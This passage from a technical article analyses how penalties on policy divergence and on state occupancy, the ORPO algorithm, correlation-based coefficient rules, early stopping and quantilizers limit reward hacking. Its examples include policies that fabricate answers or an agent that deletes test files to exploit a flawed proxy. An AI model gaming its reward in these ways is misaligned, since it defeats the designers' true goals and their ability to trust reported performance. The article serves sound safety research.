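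A simplified model of a patient shows how this can happen. Suppose that at each step, random variation in the doses changes the glucose level with a standard deviation of 1 mg/dL, and the level moves 1% of the way back to normal. Under the base policy, the level varies around normal with a standard deviation of about 7 mg/dL. Suppose a new policy gives slightly less insulin, which adds an average of 0.2 mg/dL per step. The KL divergence between the two policies' actions is only 0.02, but the average glucose level eventually settles 20 mg/dL higher, nearly three standard deviations above normal. The KL divergence between the two distributions of glucose levels is about 4, or 200 times as large. The χ² divergence is 0.04 for the actions and about 2,900 for the glucose levels.

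Making the action penalty much stronger to compensate also prevents useful changes in dosing. Laidlaw and colleagues tried 14 coefficients for a KL penalty on actions and seven for a χ² penalty. The best of the 21 gave a median true return of −73.4 thousand, slightly below the base policy's −72.6 thousand. Without any penalty, the return was −599 thousand.

### The chain rule

For KL, the three penalties are linked by a simple identity. The log-ratio of two state-action occupancies splits into two parts:

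log[ μ(s, a) / μ₀(s, a) ] = log[ μ(s) / μ₀(s) ] + log[ π(a|s) / π₀(a|s) ]

Averaging both sides over the state-action pairs that the new policy visits gives

KL(state-action occupancy) = KL(state occupancy) + Σ μ(s) · KL( π(·|s), π₀(·|s) )

The last term is exactly the action-distribution penalty. For the simplified patient, the state-action divergence is 3.98 + 0.02 = 4.00, so an action penalty omits the 3.98 that makes up almost all of the change.

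Neither term on the right can be negative, so at the same λ, a state-only penalty on a given policy is never larger than a state-action penalty. The same is true of χ², where the identity is

χ²(state-action) = χ²(state) + Σ [ μ(s)² / μ₀(s) ] · χ²( π(·|s), π₀(·|s) )

Here a change in actions costs more in states that the new policy visits more often than the base policy does.

The traffic experiments fit this ordering. The table shows median true returns in thousands for χ² penalties, and the base policy's return is −2.28.

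| λ | State only | State-action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | −59.82 | −54.35 |
| 0.00002 | −56.53 | −1.35 |
| 0.00004 | −42.24 | −1.15 |
| 0.0001 | −2.18 | −1.38 |
| 0.0002 | −2.46 | −1.85 |

The state-action penalty prevented the blocked ramp in the median run at λ = 0.00002, although results at that setting varied widely between runs. The state-only penalty needed a λ five times as large. A designer who switches between them therefore has to choose λ again.

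### Why no action penalty is safe in general

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a guarantee for penalties on occupancy, which the next section explains. They also use an environment with four states to prove that penalties on actions cannot have a similar guarantee. In the version of this environment below, the proxy and true reward have a correlation of 0.5.

| State | Share of time under the base policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
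|---|---|---|---|
| A | 37.5% | +1 | +1 |
| B | 37.5% | −1 | −1 |
| C | 12.5% | +1 | −1 |
| D | 12.5% | −1 | +1 |

A policy that starts in A, B or D stays there forever. In C it can stay or move to D, and the base policy moves with probability 1 − γ at each step. The base policy's true and proxy returns are both zero, and both rewards have a standard deviation of one.

At γ = 0.99, a policy that leaves C twice as often has a 2% chance of leaving per step instead of 1%. This is a tiny change in behaviour at any one step, but the policy has many steps in which to leave and can never come back, so it spends about 17% of its time in D and 8% in C. Its proxy return rises by 0.083 and its true return falls by the same amount.

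The next table shows the same calculation for three values of γ. The "break-even λ" is the coefficient at which the penalty cancels the gain in proxy return.

| γ | True return | KL on actions | Break-even λ | KL on states | Break-even λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.080 | 0.0038 | 21 | 0.013 | 6.1 |
| 0.99 | −0.083 | 0.00033 | 254 | 0.014 | 5.9 |
| 0.999 | −0.083 | 0.000032 | 2,584 | 0.014 | 5.9 |

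As γ approaches one, the harm stays about the same while the action penalty shrinks towards zero, so any fixed λ is too small for some γ. Laidlaw and colleagues prove this for every f-divergence, a family that includes KL and χ², and for any increasing function of the penalty. For example, taking the square root of a χ² penalty on actions makes the break-even λ grow more slowly, but it still rises from 0.8 to 2.9 to 9.1 across the three rows. With the square root of χ² on state occupancy, the break-even λ is 0.5 in every row. It is also 0.5 for smaller and larger changes in the probability of leaving, so any λ above 0.5 rules out all of them.

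The theorem implies that no formula can set a safe λ for an action penalty from the correlation r and the standard deviation σ alone, since both are the same in all three rows. Action penalties can still work in some environments, as they did in traffic, where the best χ² penalty on actions gave −1.29.

Limiting the change in actions does also limit the change in state occupancy. If both changes are measured by total variation (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability), the shift in occupancy is at most γ/(1 − γ) times the average difference in actions, or 99 times at γ = 0.99. *TeamTR* (2026), a method for fine-tuning teams of language models, uses lemmas of this kind to limit how far an update can shift occupancy. In the four-state example, the actual shift is 0.042, about half the limit of 0.083, so the large multiplier isn't just a weakness of the proof. A designer who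 also knew the full range of the proxy's errors could turn this limit into a guarantee, but the required coefficient would grow with the length of the task.

### Why the choice disappears for single-turn language models

In ordinary RLHF, the states are prompts, which the model's behaviour cannot influence, so both policies have the same state occupancy. The first term of the chain rule is therefore zero, and the state-action penalty equals the action penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that this equality holds for every f-divergence. A state-only penalty would be useless here because it would be zero for every model.

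The result for KL is similar if each token counts as a separate action. The state is then the text so far, and only one sequence of tokens leads to it. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the KL divergence between state-action occupancies then equals the action penalty multiplied by 1/(1 − γ). So the two penalties rank all policies in the same order, and a designer can switch between them by rescaling λ. Their proof doesn't cover χ² in this setting.

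*Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) relies on the same feature of text. Its proof treats each turn of a long task separately. Within a turn, adding a token leads to exactly one next state, and the environment gives no reward or response. The proof can therefore bound how much two policies' distributions over partial outputs differ when both start the turn from the same history.

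Laidlaw and colleagues' proof assumes a deterministic environment, and they expect action and occupancy penalties to differ for agents that hold long conversations or use tools. In these settings, the environment responds between turns. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) describes a typical setup, in which an agent writes something, such as code, and receives the output of running it. That output becomes part of the agent's context, but the policy doesn't assign it a probability.

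Whether the penalties differ depends on what the designer counts as the state. If the state is the entire transcript, the equivalence for KL holds even when the environment is random. Given the same transcript so far, a tool's possible outputs have the same probabilities under both policies, so those probabilities cancel in the ratio. If the state is instead what the agent is working on, such as a set of files or a customer database, many different transcripts can lead to the same state. The divergence between the two policies' distributions over states can then be much smaller than the divergence between their distributions over transcripts.

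Suppose an agent's style changes slightly, adding 0.005 to the KL divergence for each of 5,000 tokens. This adds 25 in total, although the files it produces may be identical. Now suppose the probability that it deletes the test files rises from 0.1% to 50%. This adds only about 2.8. A KL penalty on tokens would therefore mostly restrict the change in style, whereas a penalty on the state of the files would restrict the deletions and not the style. Penalising the state seems closer to what designers of such agents want. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* describes a setup in which the reward comes from tests that check the final state of the environment, however the agent got there.

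*Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (2024) replaces the usual constraint on the policy with one on state-action occupancy, to reduce compounding errors rather than reward hacking. These errors occur when an agent that imitates an expert makes a small mistake, reaches a situation the expert never faced, and then makes larger mistakes. The occupancy constraint encourages the agent to return to situations the expert knew. It works the same way in the glucose simulator, except that there the agent leaves familiar situations because of a flawed reward instead of imperfect imitation. Using the constraint against reward hacking in language-model agents would require a useful description of the environment's state, which is harder to produce for a file system than for a glucose level.

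### When a state-only penalty is enough

Laidlaw and colleagues show that their guarantee also covers state-only penalties if neither the proxy nor the true reward depends on the action, because return then depends only on how much time the policy spends in each state. If either reward depends on the action, a state-only penalty can completely miss differences in behaviour that affect reward. For example, two delivery robots might follow the same route at the same speed while one sounds its horn all the way. If the state records only position and speed, the state-only penalty between them is zero.

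A designer can check this condition for the proxy by reading its code or by varying the action while holding the state fixed, but can't check it for an unknown true reward. A state-action penalty is the better default because it applies whether or not the reward depends on actions. Its disadvantage is that, by the chain rule, it also penalises changes in action that may be harmless or useful.

The designer may still know enough to prefer a state-only penalty. They may be confident that the goal concerns only results, such as a patient's glucose level, and not how the policy achieves them. They may be able to include the relevant facts about actions in the state. For instance, the observations in the glucose simulator include earlier insulin doses, so a change in dosing also shows up in later states. The base policy's actions may also be poor or partly arbitrary, which is a reason not to penalise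 the new policy for departing from them.

The condition fails in the traffic environment, where both the proxy and the true reward include acceleration, the action that the policy chooses. Liu and colleagues, who reused the environment, list the terms in both rewards.

### Results for the three targets

The table gives the best median true return for each target with a χ² penalty, and the base policy's return. Traffic and glucose results are in thousands. In the pandemic simulator, the policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out the political cost. In the gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy adds a bonus for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato appears to be watered.

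| Environment | Action | State | State-action | Base policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1.29 | −2.18 | −1.15 | −2.28 |
| Pandemic | −12.29 | −10.68 | −11.17 | −12.26 |
| Glucose | −74.8 | −54.7 | −47.6 | −72.6 |
| Gridworld | 6.24 | 9.07 | 9.17 | 5.86 |

Each figure is for the coefficient that gave the highest true return, which a designer without access to the true reward could not have identified. State-action occupancy did clearly better in traffic and glucose, and state occupancy did better in the pandemic simulator. The difference in the gridworld is about the size of the variation between runs.

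Whether the rewards depend on the action explains only part of this pattern. It fits the traffic results, where the state-only penalty barely improved on the base policy and did worse than the action penalty. It fits the pandemic results less well, because Liu and colleagues report that both pandemic rewards include terms for keeping restrictions low and changing them smoothly. These terms depend on the lockdown level that the policy selects, and whether they count as depending on the action or the state depends partly on how the simulator records the current level.

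As in the language-model sweep, the number of coefficients that worked may matter more than the best result. Within each environment, Laidlaw and colleagues tried the same seven χ² coefficients for every target, giving 28 combinations of environment and coefficient per target. The state-action penalty beat the base policy in 17 of them, the state-only penalty in 14 and the action penalty in seven, five of which were in the gridworld. These counts depend on the range of coefficients tried, but they support state-action occupancy as the default and give little support for action penalties in tasks with many steps.

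An occupancy penalty can still fail if the hack gains too much proxy reward. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tests this in several gridworlds by comparing three policies: a safe starting policy, one that was trained on the proxy and hacks it, and one trained on the true reward. For each of ten random seeds, it checks whether any λ would rank the policy trained on the true reward above the other two, and in many cases none would.

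The reason is a simple comparison. Suppose the hacking policy has both a higher proxy return and a larger divergence than the policy trained on the true reward. A suitable λ then exists only if the policy trained on the true reward gains more proxy return per unit of divergence:

(J_true − J_safe) / D_true > (J_hack − J_safe) / D_hack

Here J is the proxy return and D is the divergence from the safe policy. When the inequality fails, any penalty strong enough to rule out the hack also rules out the best policy. This test is stricter than the designer needs, because it considers only three policies. A policy between the safe one and the best one might still have the highest penalised return at some λ and improve on the safe policy.

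### How ORPO estimates the penalty

An action penalty is easy to calculate from the two policies' action probabilities. Occupancy can't be calculated from these probabilities alone because it also depends on how the environment responds over many steps, so Laidlaw and colleagues' algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), estimates it from samples. (Odds Ratio Preference Optimization, an unrelated method for language models, has the same acronym.) In the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulators, training starts from the base policy. Each round has five steps.

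1. Run the current policy and the base policy, and collect the same number of trajectories from each.

2. Train a second network, the *discriminator*, to tell the two sets apart. For each state-action pair it outputs a number d, and training minimises

   E[ log(1 + e^(−d)) ] + E₀[ log(1 + e^d) ]

   where E is the average over the current policy's samples and E₀ the average over the base policy's. For a single pair, setting the derivative to zero gives e^d = μ(s, a)/μ₀(s, a). A perfectly trained discriminator therefore outputs the log-ratio of the two occupancies. For a state-only penalty, the discriminator sees only the state.

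3. Estimate χ² as the average of e^d − 1 over the current policy's samples, leaving out the highest and lowest 1% of values.

4. Replace the proxy reward for each pair with an adjusted reward:

   P(s, a) − (λ / √χ²) · (e^d − 1)

5. Update the policy with PPO to increase the adjusted reward, then start again.

The adjusted reward follows from the objective, which subtracts λ√χ² from the proxy return. A small increase in the time spent on a state-action pair raises √χ² at a rate of e^d/√χ², so the adjusted reward subtracts λ times that amount for each visit. Replacing e^d with e^d − 1 shifts every reward equally, so it does not affect which policy is best. With this replacement, if χ² is 4, a visit to a pair that the policy visits 50 times as often as the base receives a penalty of 24.5λ. A visit to a pair it visits half as often as the base receives a bonus of 0.25λ. For a KL penalty, the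 adjusted reward is P(s, a) − λd.

Because the χ² version exponentiates the discriminator's output, a moderate error in d can become a very large error in the reward. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore clip the penalty term in step 4 to a fixed range, in addition to trimming the average in step 3. Trimming tends to make the estimate of χ² too low, which increases the multiplier λ/√χ² and so strengthens the penalty, whereas clipping caps the penalty on the rare behaviour that χ² is supposed to penalise most.

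In traffic, the clipping limit is 50,000 times the proxy's standard deviation σ, so it should rarely matter. In the pandemic simulator it is only 1.25σ, so a policy could benefit from behaviour that the base policy never shows if the proxy reward for it exceeded that limit. Laidlaw and colleagues found that making the limit ten times larger or smaller changed the results little, but removing it caused numerical errors that stopped training. The order of the steps mattered more in the pandemic simulator, where training the discriminator after the policy lowered the best result from −10.68 to −11.51 and made it more variable.

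### When the discriminator is wrong

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the discriminator's output with the correct log-ratio in the glucose simulator and found a good match. But when Liu and colleagues examined the original code in other environments, they found that the discriminator received only a few updates in each round, and that in traffic its loss stayed near 1.4 throughout training. A discriminator that outputs zero for every pair, and so cannot tell the policies apart, has a loss of 2 log 2, or about 1.39. The estimated penalty would then be close to zero whatever the policy did.

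A flat loss could also mean that the two policies were almost identical. But when Liu and colleagues trained the discriminator for much longer, with 200 passes over the data per round, its loss fell from 1.4 to below 0.2. The policies in those runs were therefore distinguishable, unless the discriminator had only memorised its training samples, which a test on new trajectories would show. Longer training reduced the loss only a little in the glucose and pandemic simulators, where Liu and colleagues stopped it early.

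They then compared ORPO with the original and the longer discriminator training. The table shows returns on a scale where the base policy scores zero. The worst-case return is the lowest true return consistent with an assumed correlation, ignoring behaviour that the base policy never showed.

| Environment | True return, original | True return, longer | Worst case, original | Worst case, longer |
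|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.91 | 10.26 | −19,600 | −13,500 |
| Pandemic | −1.04 | 1.18 | −5.31 million | −4.46 million |
| Glucose | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −8.8 |
| Gridworld | 6.28 | 4.00 | −1.51 | −1.09 |

Longer training improved the worst case in all four environments. In the pandemic simulator, it turned reward hacking into a small improvement on the base policy. But in traffic and the gridworld, the true return fell by more than a third. One likely reason is that a more accurate discriminator outputs larger ratios, which strengthens the penalty at the same λ. Liu and colleagues kept the recommended coefficients, which Laidlaw and colleagues had chosen with the weaker discriminator. A smaller λ might have recovered some of the loss, but the comparison didn't include one.

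Longer training can't remove every error. Liu and colleagues prove a bound on the error in the estimated ratio that shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data. They also suspect the discriminator can miss rare behaviour. In the pandemic and glucose simulators, it flagged no state-action pairs as new to the base policy, which could mean there were none or it failed to detect them.

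These errors also make it less safe for the designer to fall back on a λ large enough to return the base policy. In Laidlaw and colleagues' glucose experiments, the largest KL coefficient on state-action occupancy gave −118.5, far below the base policy's −72.6, even though training had started from the base policy. A KL penalty on actions, which needs no discriminator, gave −88.6 at the same coefficient, so discriminator errors may account for part of the shortfall, but not all of it. A designer who uses ORPO with a large λ should still compare the trained policy's glucose levels, or whatever the state records, with the base policy's before relying on the trained policy.

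## Deriving the coefficient from the quality of the proxy

Laidlaw and colleagues derive the coefficient of an occupancy penalty from the proxy's standard deviation σ and its correlation r with the true reward, both under the base policy.

### The bound and its proof

Take any policy π that visits only state-action pairs the base policy also visits. Write χ² for the divergence between the two state-action occupancies, and write the gain in proxy return in units of σ:

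Z = ( J(π, P) − J(π₀, P) ) / σ

Laidlaw and colleagues' main theorem is that

( J(π, T) − J(π₀, T) ) / σ_T ≥ (1/r) · ( Z − √(1 − r²) · √χ² )

The left side is the gain in true return, in units of the true reward's standard deviation. If the right side is positive, the new policy is better than the base policy.

The proof has four steps.

1. Rescale both rewards so that each has mean zero and standard deviation one under the base policy. Call the results p and t. The average of p · t under the base policy is r. Under π, the average of p is Z and the average of t is the left side of the theorem.

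2. Split the proxy into p = r · t + e. The true reward explains the part r · t, and e is the error that training can exploit. Under the base policy, e has mean zero and variance 1 − 2r² + r² = 1 − r².

3. Average the split under π, which gives Z = r · E[t] + E[e]. Since e has mean zero under the base policy, subtracting that mean changes nothing:

   E[e] = Σ (μ − μ₀) · e = Σ [ √μ₀ · e ] · [ (μ − μ₀) / √μ₀ ]

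4. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a sum of products is at most the product of the two root sums of squares. The first root is √(1 − r²) and the second is √χ². So E[e] is at most √(1 − r²) · √χ², and solving step 3 for E[t] gives the theorem.

The proof does not depend on how π was trained, so the bound holds for a policy trained with a KL penalty or with no penalty, as long as someone can measure its χ² divergence.

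### The rule for λ

The policy with the best guarantee is the one that maximises Z − √(1 − r²) · √χ². Multiplying by σ and dropping a constant turns this into an ordinary penalised objective:

J(π, P) − λ · √χ², with λ = σ · √(1 − r²)

| r | λ/σ |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 |
| 0.3 | 0.954 |
| 0.5 | 0.866 |
| 0.7 | 0.714 |
| 0.9 | 0.436 |
| 0.99 | 0.141 |

λ changes by a factor of only 2.3 between r = 0.1 and r = 0.9, so a designer with a vague idea of the proxy's quality can still get a fairly definite coefficient, unless they believe the proxy is nearly perfect.

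The rule also gives large coefficients. Applying Cauchy–Schwarz to p instead of e shows that Z is at most √χ², so at λ = σ no policy can beat the base policy's penalised return, and the penalty prevents all optimisation. For most values of r, the rule gives a coefficient just below σ. The best coefficients in Laidlaw and colleagues' simulators were mostly around 0.2σ, which the rule gives only when r = 0.98.

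In the earlier example with evasive, helpful and fabricated answers, σ is 0.50 and r is 0.90, so the rule gives λ = 0.21. The optimal policy under this penalty gives the helpful answer 98.5% of the time and the fabrication 1.5% of the time. Its true return is 0.93, compared with 0.395 for the base policy and 0.60 for the best KL coefficient. The theorem guarantees a gain of 0.40, and the actual gain is 0.53.

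The rule gives λ as the coefficient for a penalty on √χ². A penalty on χ² itself needs a coefficient of λ/(2√χ²), where χ² is the divergence of the final policy. In the example, that coefficient is 0.083. A designer would not know the final divergence before training, so the rule does not directly give a coefficient for a penalty on χ², which is what Laidlaw and colleagues used in their language-model runs. They offer no formula for KL.

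### Better proxies give stronger guarantees

The factor 1/r makes it look as if a worse proxy leads to a larger guaranteed gain. It doesn't, because √(1 − r²) grows as r falls. Since Z is at most √χ², the guaranteed gain is at most

(1 − √(1 − r²)) / r · √χ²

The multiplier of √χ² rises with r, from 0.05 at r = 0.1 to 0.27 at r = 0.5 and 0.63 at r = 0.9. Laidlaw and colleagues get the direction wrong when they write that the bound decreases as a function of r, although they also note that the multiplier increases.

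The same is true for any single policy. With Z and χ² held fixed, the derivative of the guarantee with respect to r is

( √χ² / √(1 − r²) − Z ) / r²

which is positive because Z is at most √χ². This has a useful consequence for someone who has to guess. If the guess for r is too low, the guarantee is weaker than it could be but still valid. If the guess is too high, the guarantee may be false.

### When the rule rejects a better policy

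The theorem can fail to approve a policy that really is an improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for every r between 0 and 1 there is an environment in which some policy has a higher proxy return and a higher true return than the base policy, but no policy has a positive guarantee. For r = 0.5 their construction reduces to three kinds of behaviour:

| Behaviour | Share under the base policy | Proxy reward | True reward | Another possible true reward |
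|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1/3 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| C | 1/3 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The environment fixes the share of C, so a policy can only trade B for A. Replacing B with A completely raises the proxy return from 0 to 1/3 and the true return from 0 to 2/3. But Z is 0.41, while √(1 − r²) · √χ² is 0.71, so the guarantee is negative. A partial replacement shrinks both numbers in the same proportion, so the rule returns the base policy.

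The last column, which is not part of their construction, shows why a cleverer use of r would not help. It has the same mean, standard deviation and correlation with the proxy as the true reward, but if it were the true reward, replacing B with A would lower the true return by 1/3. A designer who knows only r cannot tell the two apart without other information, such as a few labels on B.

Laidlaw and colleagues also construct, for every r, an environment where the guarantee can be positive and maximising it produces the best possible policy. Whether the rule permits any improvement therefore depends on the environment, and a designer can find out only by training a policy and measuring Z and χ².

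### The weakest correlation that certifies a policy

These measurements also allow a test that Laidlaw and colleagues do not propose but that follows from their bound. The guarantee is positive when Z is greater than √(1 − r²) · √χ². For a policy with a positive Z, solving for r gives a break-even correlation:

r* = √(1 − Z²/χ²)

If the proxy's correlation r with the true reward is above r*, the policy is certain to beat the base policy. For example, a policy with Z = 0.8 and χ² = 1 has r* = 0.6. After training, the designer can compute r* without true rewards and judge whether r is above it. This is often easier than naming a value for r before training.

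The next table applies the test to the KL-trained policies from the three-answer example, where r is 0.90. Gains are changes in true return relative to the base policy.

| KL coefficient | Z | √χ² | r* | Guaranteed gain at r = 0.90 | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 1.31 | 3.29 | 0.92 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
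| 0.3 | 3.79 | 20.6 | 0.98 | −2.83 | −2.67 |

The test accepts the two policies that improve on the base policy and rejects the two that hack the proxy. The bound is unusually tight here because nearly all of the proxy's error lies in one response, the same one that training exploits. The table also shows that the test is sensitive to r. A designer who believed the correlation was 0.95 would accept the policy at 0.5, which does worse than the base policy.

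Training at several coefficients and keeping the policy with the lowest r* would nearly always select the smallest change, although that policy relies least on the proxy being accurate. Suppose a policy multiplies the base probability of each response by 1 + c · p, for a small number c. Then Z and √χ² both equal c, and r* is zero. Any positive correlation is enough to certify this policy, but its true gain is only r · c standard deviations. As training goes further, √χ² usually grows faster than Z, so r* rises. In the table, the coefficient of 2 has the lowest r* but only about half the gain of the coefficient of 0.8.

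A better procedure is to discard every policy whose r* is above a cautious estimate of r, then choose the remaining policy with the largest guaranteed gain at that estimate. In the table, this selects 0.8, close to the best KL coefficient of 0.82.

### Estimating r from labels

Liu and colleagues note that neither their method nor ORPO has a principled way to choose r when it is unknown. They mainly suggest collecting true rewards for a sample of the base policy's state-action pairs, calculating the sample correlation, and using Fisher's transformation to put a confidence interval around it.

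For an estimate r̂ from n independent labels, the calculation is

z = ½ · log[ (1 + r̂) / (1 − r̂) ]

The standard error of z is about 1/√(n − 3). With 100 labels and an estimate of 0.6, z is 0.693 and its standard error is 0.102. The 95% interval for z runs from 0.494 to 0.892, which converts to an interval for r from 0.46 to 0.71. The corresponding values of λ/σ are 0.89 and 0.70. Underestimating r is safer than overestimating it, so a cautious designer would use 0.46 and set λ to 0.89σ. With 400 labels the lower limit would rise to 0.53, but λ would fall only to 0.85σ, so collecting more labels for this purpose soon stops being worthwhile.

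The labels must be independent, but consecutive steps of one run usually resemble each other. If traffic is heavy now, it will probably be heavy a second later. Suppose the correlation between one step and the next is 0.9 for both rewards. By a standard approximation, 1,000 consecutive steps then carry about as much information as 105 independent ones, and an interval that treats them as independent is about three times too narrow. The designer can avoid this by labelling one step from each of many runs. If they pick step k with probability (1 − γ)γᵏ, the sample also has the discounting that the definition of r requires. At γ = 0.99, the chosen step is on average 99 steps into the run.

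Random errors by the human graders lower the estimated correlation. If half the variance in their scores is noise, an actual correlation of 0.85 will look like 0.6, and the resulting λ will be larger than necessary. Errors that the graders share with the proxy are worse, because they raise the estimate. For example, a reward model and a hurried physician may both prefer a confident note to an accurate one.

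The most serious problem is rare behaviour. In the three-answer example, the proxy and the true reward disagree only on fabrications, and a sample of 100 outputs will probably contain none. The estimate of r is then exactly 1, Fisher's interval shrinks to a point, and the rule gives λ = 0. Without a penalty, the policy fabricates every time. If the sample contains one fabrication, the estimate is about 0.34. The actual value is 0.90, and a sample of 100 is very unlikely to give an estimate close to it.

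Fisher's interval assumes that both rewards are roughly normally distributed, which is badly wrong for a proxy with rare, extreme errors. A designer who finds almost perfect agreement in a small sample should therefore not rely on the interval alone, and could cap r at, say, 0.9, which keeps λ at 0.44σ or above.

For a learned reward, a designer can instead use Laidlaw and colleagues' earlier result that r is at least 1 − ε, where ε is the mean squared error as a fraction of the true reward's variance. A slightly tighter version of their algebra gives r ≥ √(1 − ε), which simplifies the rule to λ = σ√ε. An error of a tenth of the variance then gives λ = 0.32σ instead of 0.44σ. The designer has to measure the error on held-out samples, and a small sample can miss rare failures, just as a small set of labels can.

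If a team resets the reference policy partway through training, it has to measure σ and r again.

### Unfamiliar behaviour and poor divergence estimates

The theorem also requires that the new policy visit only state-action pairs that the base policy also visits, because r contains no information about any others. An exact χ² penalty enforces this, since any chance of visiting another pair makes the divergence infinite. Language models always meet the requirement formally, because they give every response some probability, but χ² can still be enormous.

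In practice the penalty is an estimate. ORPO's discriminator outputs finite numbers, and its estimate of χ² leaves out the highest 1% of values. Suppose a behaviour makes up 0.9% of what the new policy does and one millionth of what the base policy does. It adds 81 to χ², all of which the trimmed estimate omits. This underestimate may do no harm during training, but it is dangerous when calculating r*. If Z is 0.8 and a designer estimates χ² as 1 when it is really 4, r* appears to be 0.6 but is actually 0.92.

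Experiments by Liu and colleagues show how far practice can depart from the theorem. They took nine values of r from 0.1 to 0.9, calculated λ by the rule for each and trained policies with ORPO in four simulators. In 21 of the 36 cases, the policy earned less true return than the base policy, although several of the pandemic results were within the noise. The most informative cases are those with r = 0.1, which gives the largest λ:

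| Environment | λ | True return with ORPO | Base policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.000199 | −1,064 | −1,004 |
| Pandemic | 0.080 | −12.22 | −12.01 |
| Glucose (thousands) | 0.050 | −90.2 | −79.7 |
| Gridworld | 0.050 | 0.46 | 5.96 |

At this setting, the optimal policy should match or beat the base policy for any proxy with a correlation of at least 0.1, but every trained policy did worse. A poor choice of r can explain this only if the actual correlations were below 0.1. Otherwise, either the estimated penalty was wrong or training did not find the optimum.

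There is some direct evidence of a bad estimate. State-action pairs that never appeared in Liu and colleagues' samples from the base policy took up 0.8% of the policy's time in the gridworld and 0.6% in traffic. An accurate penalty should have been extremely large for such visits. However, a bad estimate may not be the whole explanation. In Laidlaw and colleagues' gridworld runs, the same λ of 0.05 gave a true return of 7.99, well above the base policy's. It isn't clear why the two groups' results differ so much, but the formula for λ evidently does not protect a designer from problems in the rest of the training procedure.

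### Stopping by the angle between rewards

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) also derives the amount of optimisation from an assumption about the proxy's quality, but uses the result to decide when to stop training.

A reward function can be written as a vector with one number for each state-action pair, and so can a policy's occupancy measure. The policy's return is the dot product of the two. Some parts of the reward vector do not affect which policy is better, because changing the policy cannot move the occupancy measure in those directions. After removing those parts from both the proxy and the true reward, θ is the angle between what remains of each. The angle is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

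Suppose training moves from policy A to policy B. The rule is to stop at A if

( J(B, P) − J(A, P) ) / ‖μ_B − μ_A‖ < sin θ · ‖P‖

where ‖…‖ is the ordinary length of a vector, and P has already lost its irrelevant parts. The left side is the gain in proxy return per unit of distance. Dividing it by ‖P‖ gives the cosine of the angle between the proxy and the step from A to B. The true reward may point up to θ further away from the step. If the two angles add up to more than 90°, some possible true reward falls as a result of the step, and the inequality describes exactly this case. At θ = 30°, for instance, training should stop once the gain per unit of distance falls below half its theoretical maximum. (Anyone implementing the method should follow the theorem, because the paper's pseudocode has the inequality reversed.)

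If training always takes the steepest route, the gain per unit of distance never rises, so the first stopping point is also the policy on that route with the best worst-case true return. Real training only approximates the steepest route. The only harm from deviating is that the rule may stop training at a worse policy, and the true return still does not fall.

This rule has the same form as the break-even test. The correlation r is the cosine of an angle, with each state-action pair weighted by how often the base policy visits it, so √(1 − r²) is the sine of that angle. The term √χ² is a distance between occupancies that gives more weight to changes in rare behaviour. A policy therefore passes Laidlaw and colleagues' bound when its proxy gain per unit of distance is above the sine of an angle, as in Karwowski and colleagues' rule. Laidlaw and colleagues measure distance from the base policy,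 and Karwowski and colleagues measure it from the previous policy in training.

The weights make a large difference. In the three-answer example, a correlation of 0.90 corresponds to an angle of 25°, but Karwowski and colleagues' angle is 150° because it gives the fabrication as much weight as the other two answers. No optimisation is safe above 90°, so their rule would leave the policy unchanged, whereas the correlation-based rule more than doubles the true return. However, their angle also covers behaviour the base policy never shows, so the designer doesn't need a trusted base policy but must be confident in the proxy for all behaviour.

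Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, including gridworlds, random environments with up to 512 states and a walk along a cliff edge. They drew pairs of random reward functions, used one of each pair as the true reward and blended the two to make proxies at various angles to it. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of about 30,000 runs without early stopping, but never fell when they stopped early using the correct θ.

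Early stopping lost an average of about 10% of the true reward in the random environments, 30% in the gridworlds and 44% in the cliff environment. In most runs, the true reward would not have fallen with further optimisation, so stopping early often only reduced it. The loss tended to be smaller when θ was small.

The guarantee also holds only if the assumed θ is at least as large as the actual angle. If it is smaller, Karwowski and colleagues warn that the result can be as bad as training without any stopping rule. They suggest estimating θ from the amount of training data behind a learned reward, or from expert judgements of the true reward. Both are difficult because the angle gives behaviour nobody has seen as much weight as observed behaviour. Their method also needs the occupancy measure at every stage of training. In a large environment, estimating it takes a lot of computation and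 gives noisy results.

They also give a penalised version, which finds the best worst-case policy overall instead of the best one on a single training path. It penalises the part of the occupancy vector perpendicular to the proxy, with coefficient tan θ · ‖P‖. This coefficient grows without limit as θ approaches 90°, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues' λ never exceeds σ.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) starts from how much harm the designer will accept. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market. The agent's utility function, which corresponds to the proxy reward, leaves out the harm of causing a crash.

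A *q-quantilizer* ranks the base policy's actions by proxy reward and samples from the top fraction q, in proportion to the actions' probabilities under the base policy. It is the base policy at q = 1, and as q approaches zero it always picks the action with the highest proxy reward. For a language model, a developer could approximate a 0.1-quantilizer without any training by drawing 100 responses and choosing one of the ten highest-scoring at random.

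No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base policy. If C is any hidden cost that is never negative, it follows that

E[C] ≤ (1/q) · E₀[C]

A q-quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base policy, so a 0.1-quantilizer's is at most ten times. The designer can therefore choose q from the multiple of the base policy's cost they can tolerate. If the base policy is a human driver who has an accident once in 100,000 trips, and the designer would accept one in 20,000, the multiple is five and q is 0.2.

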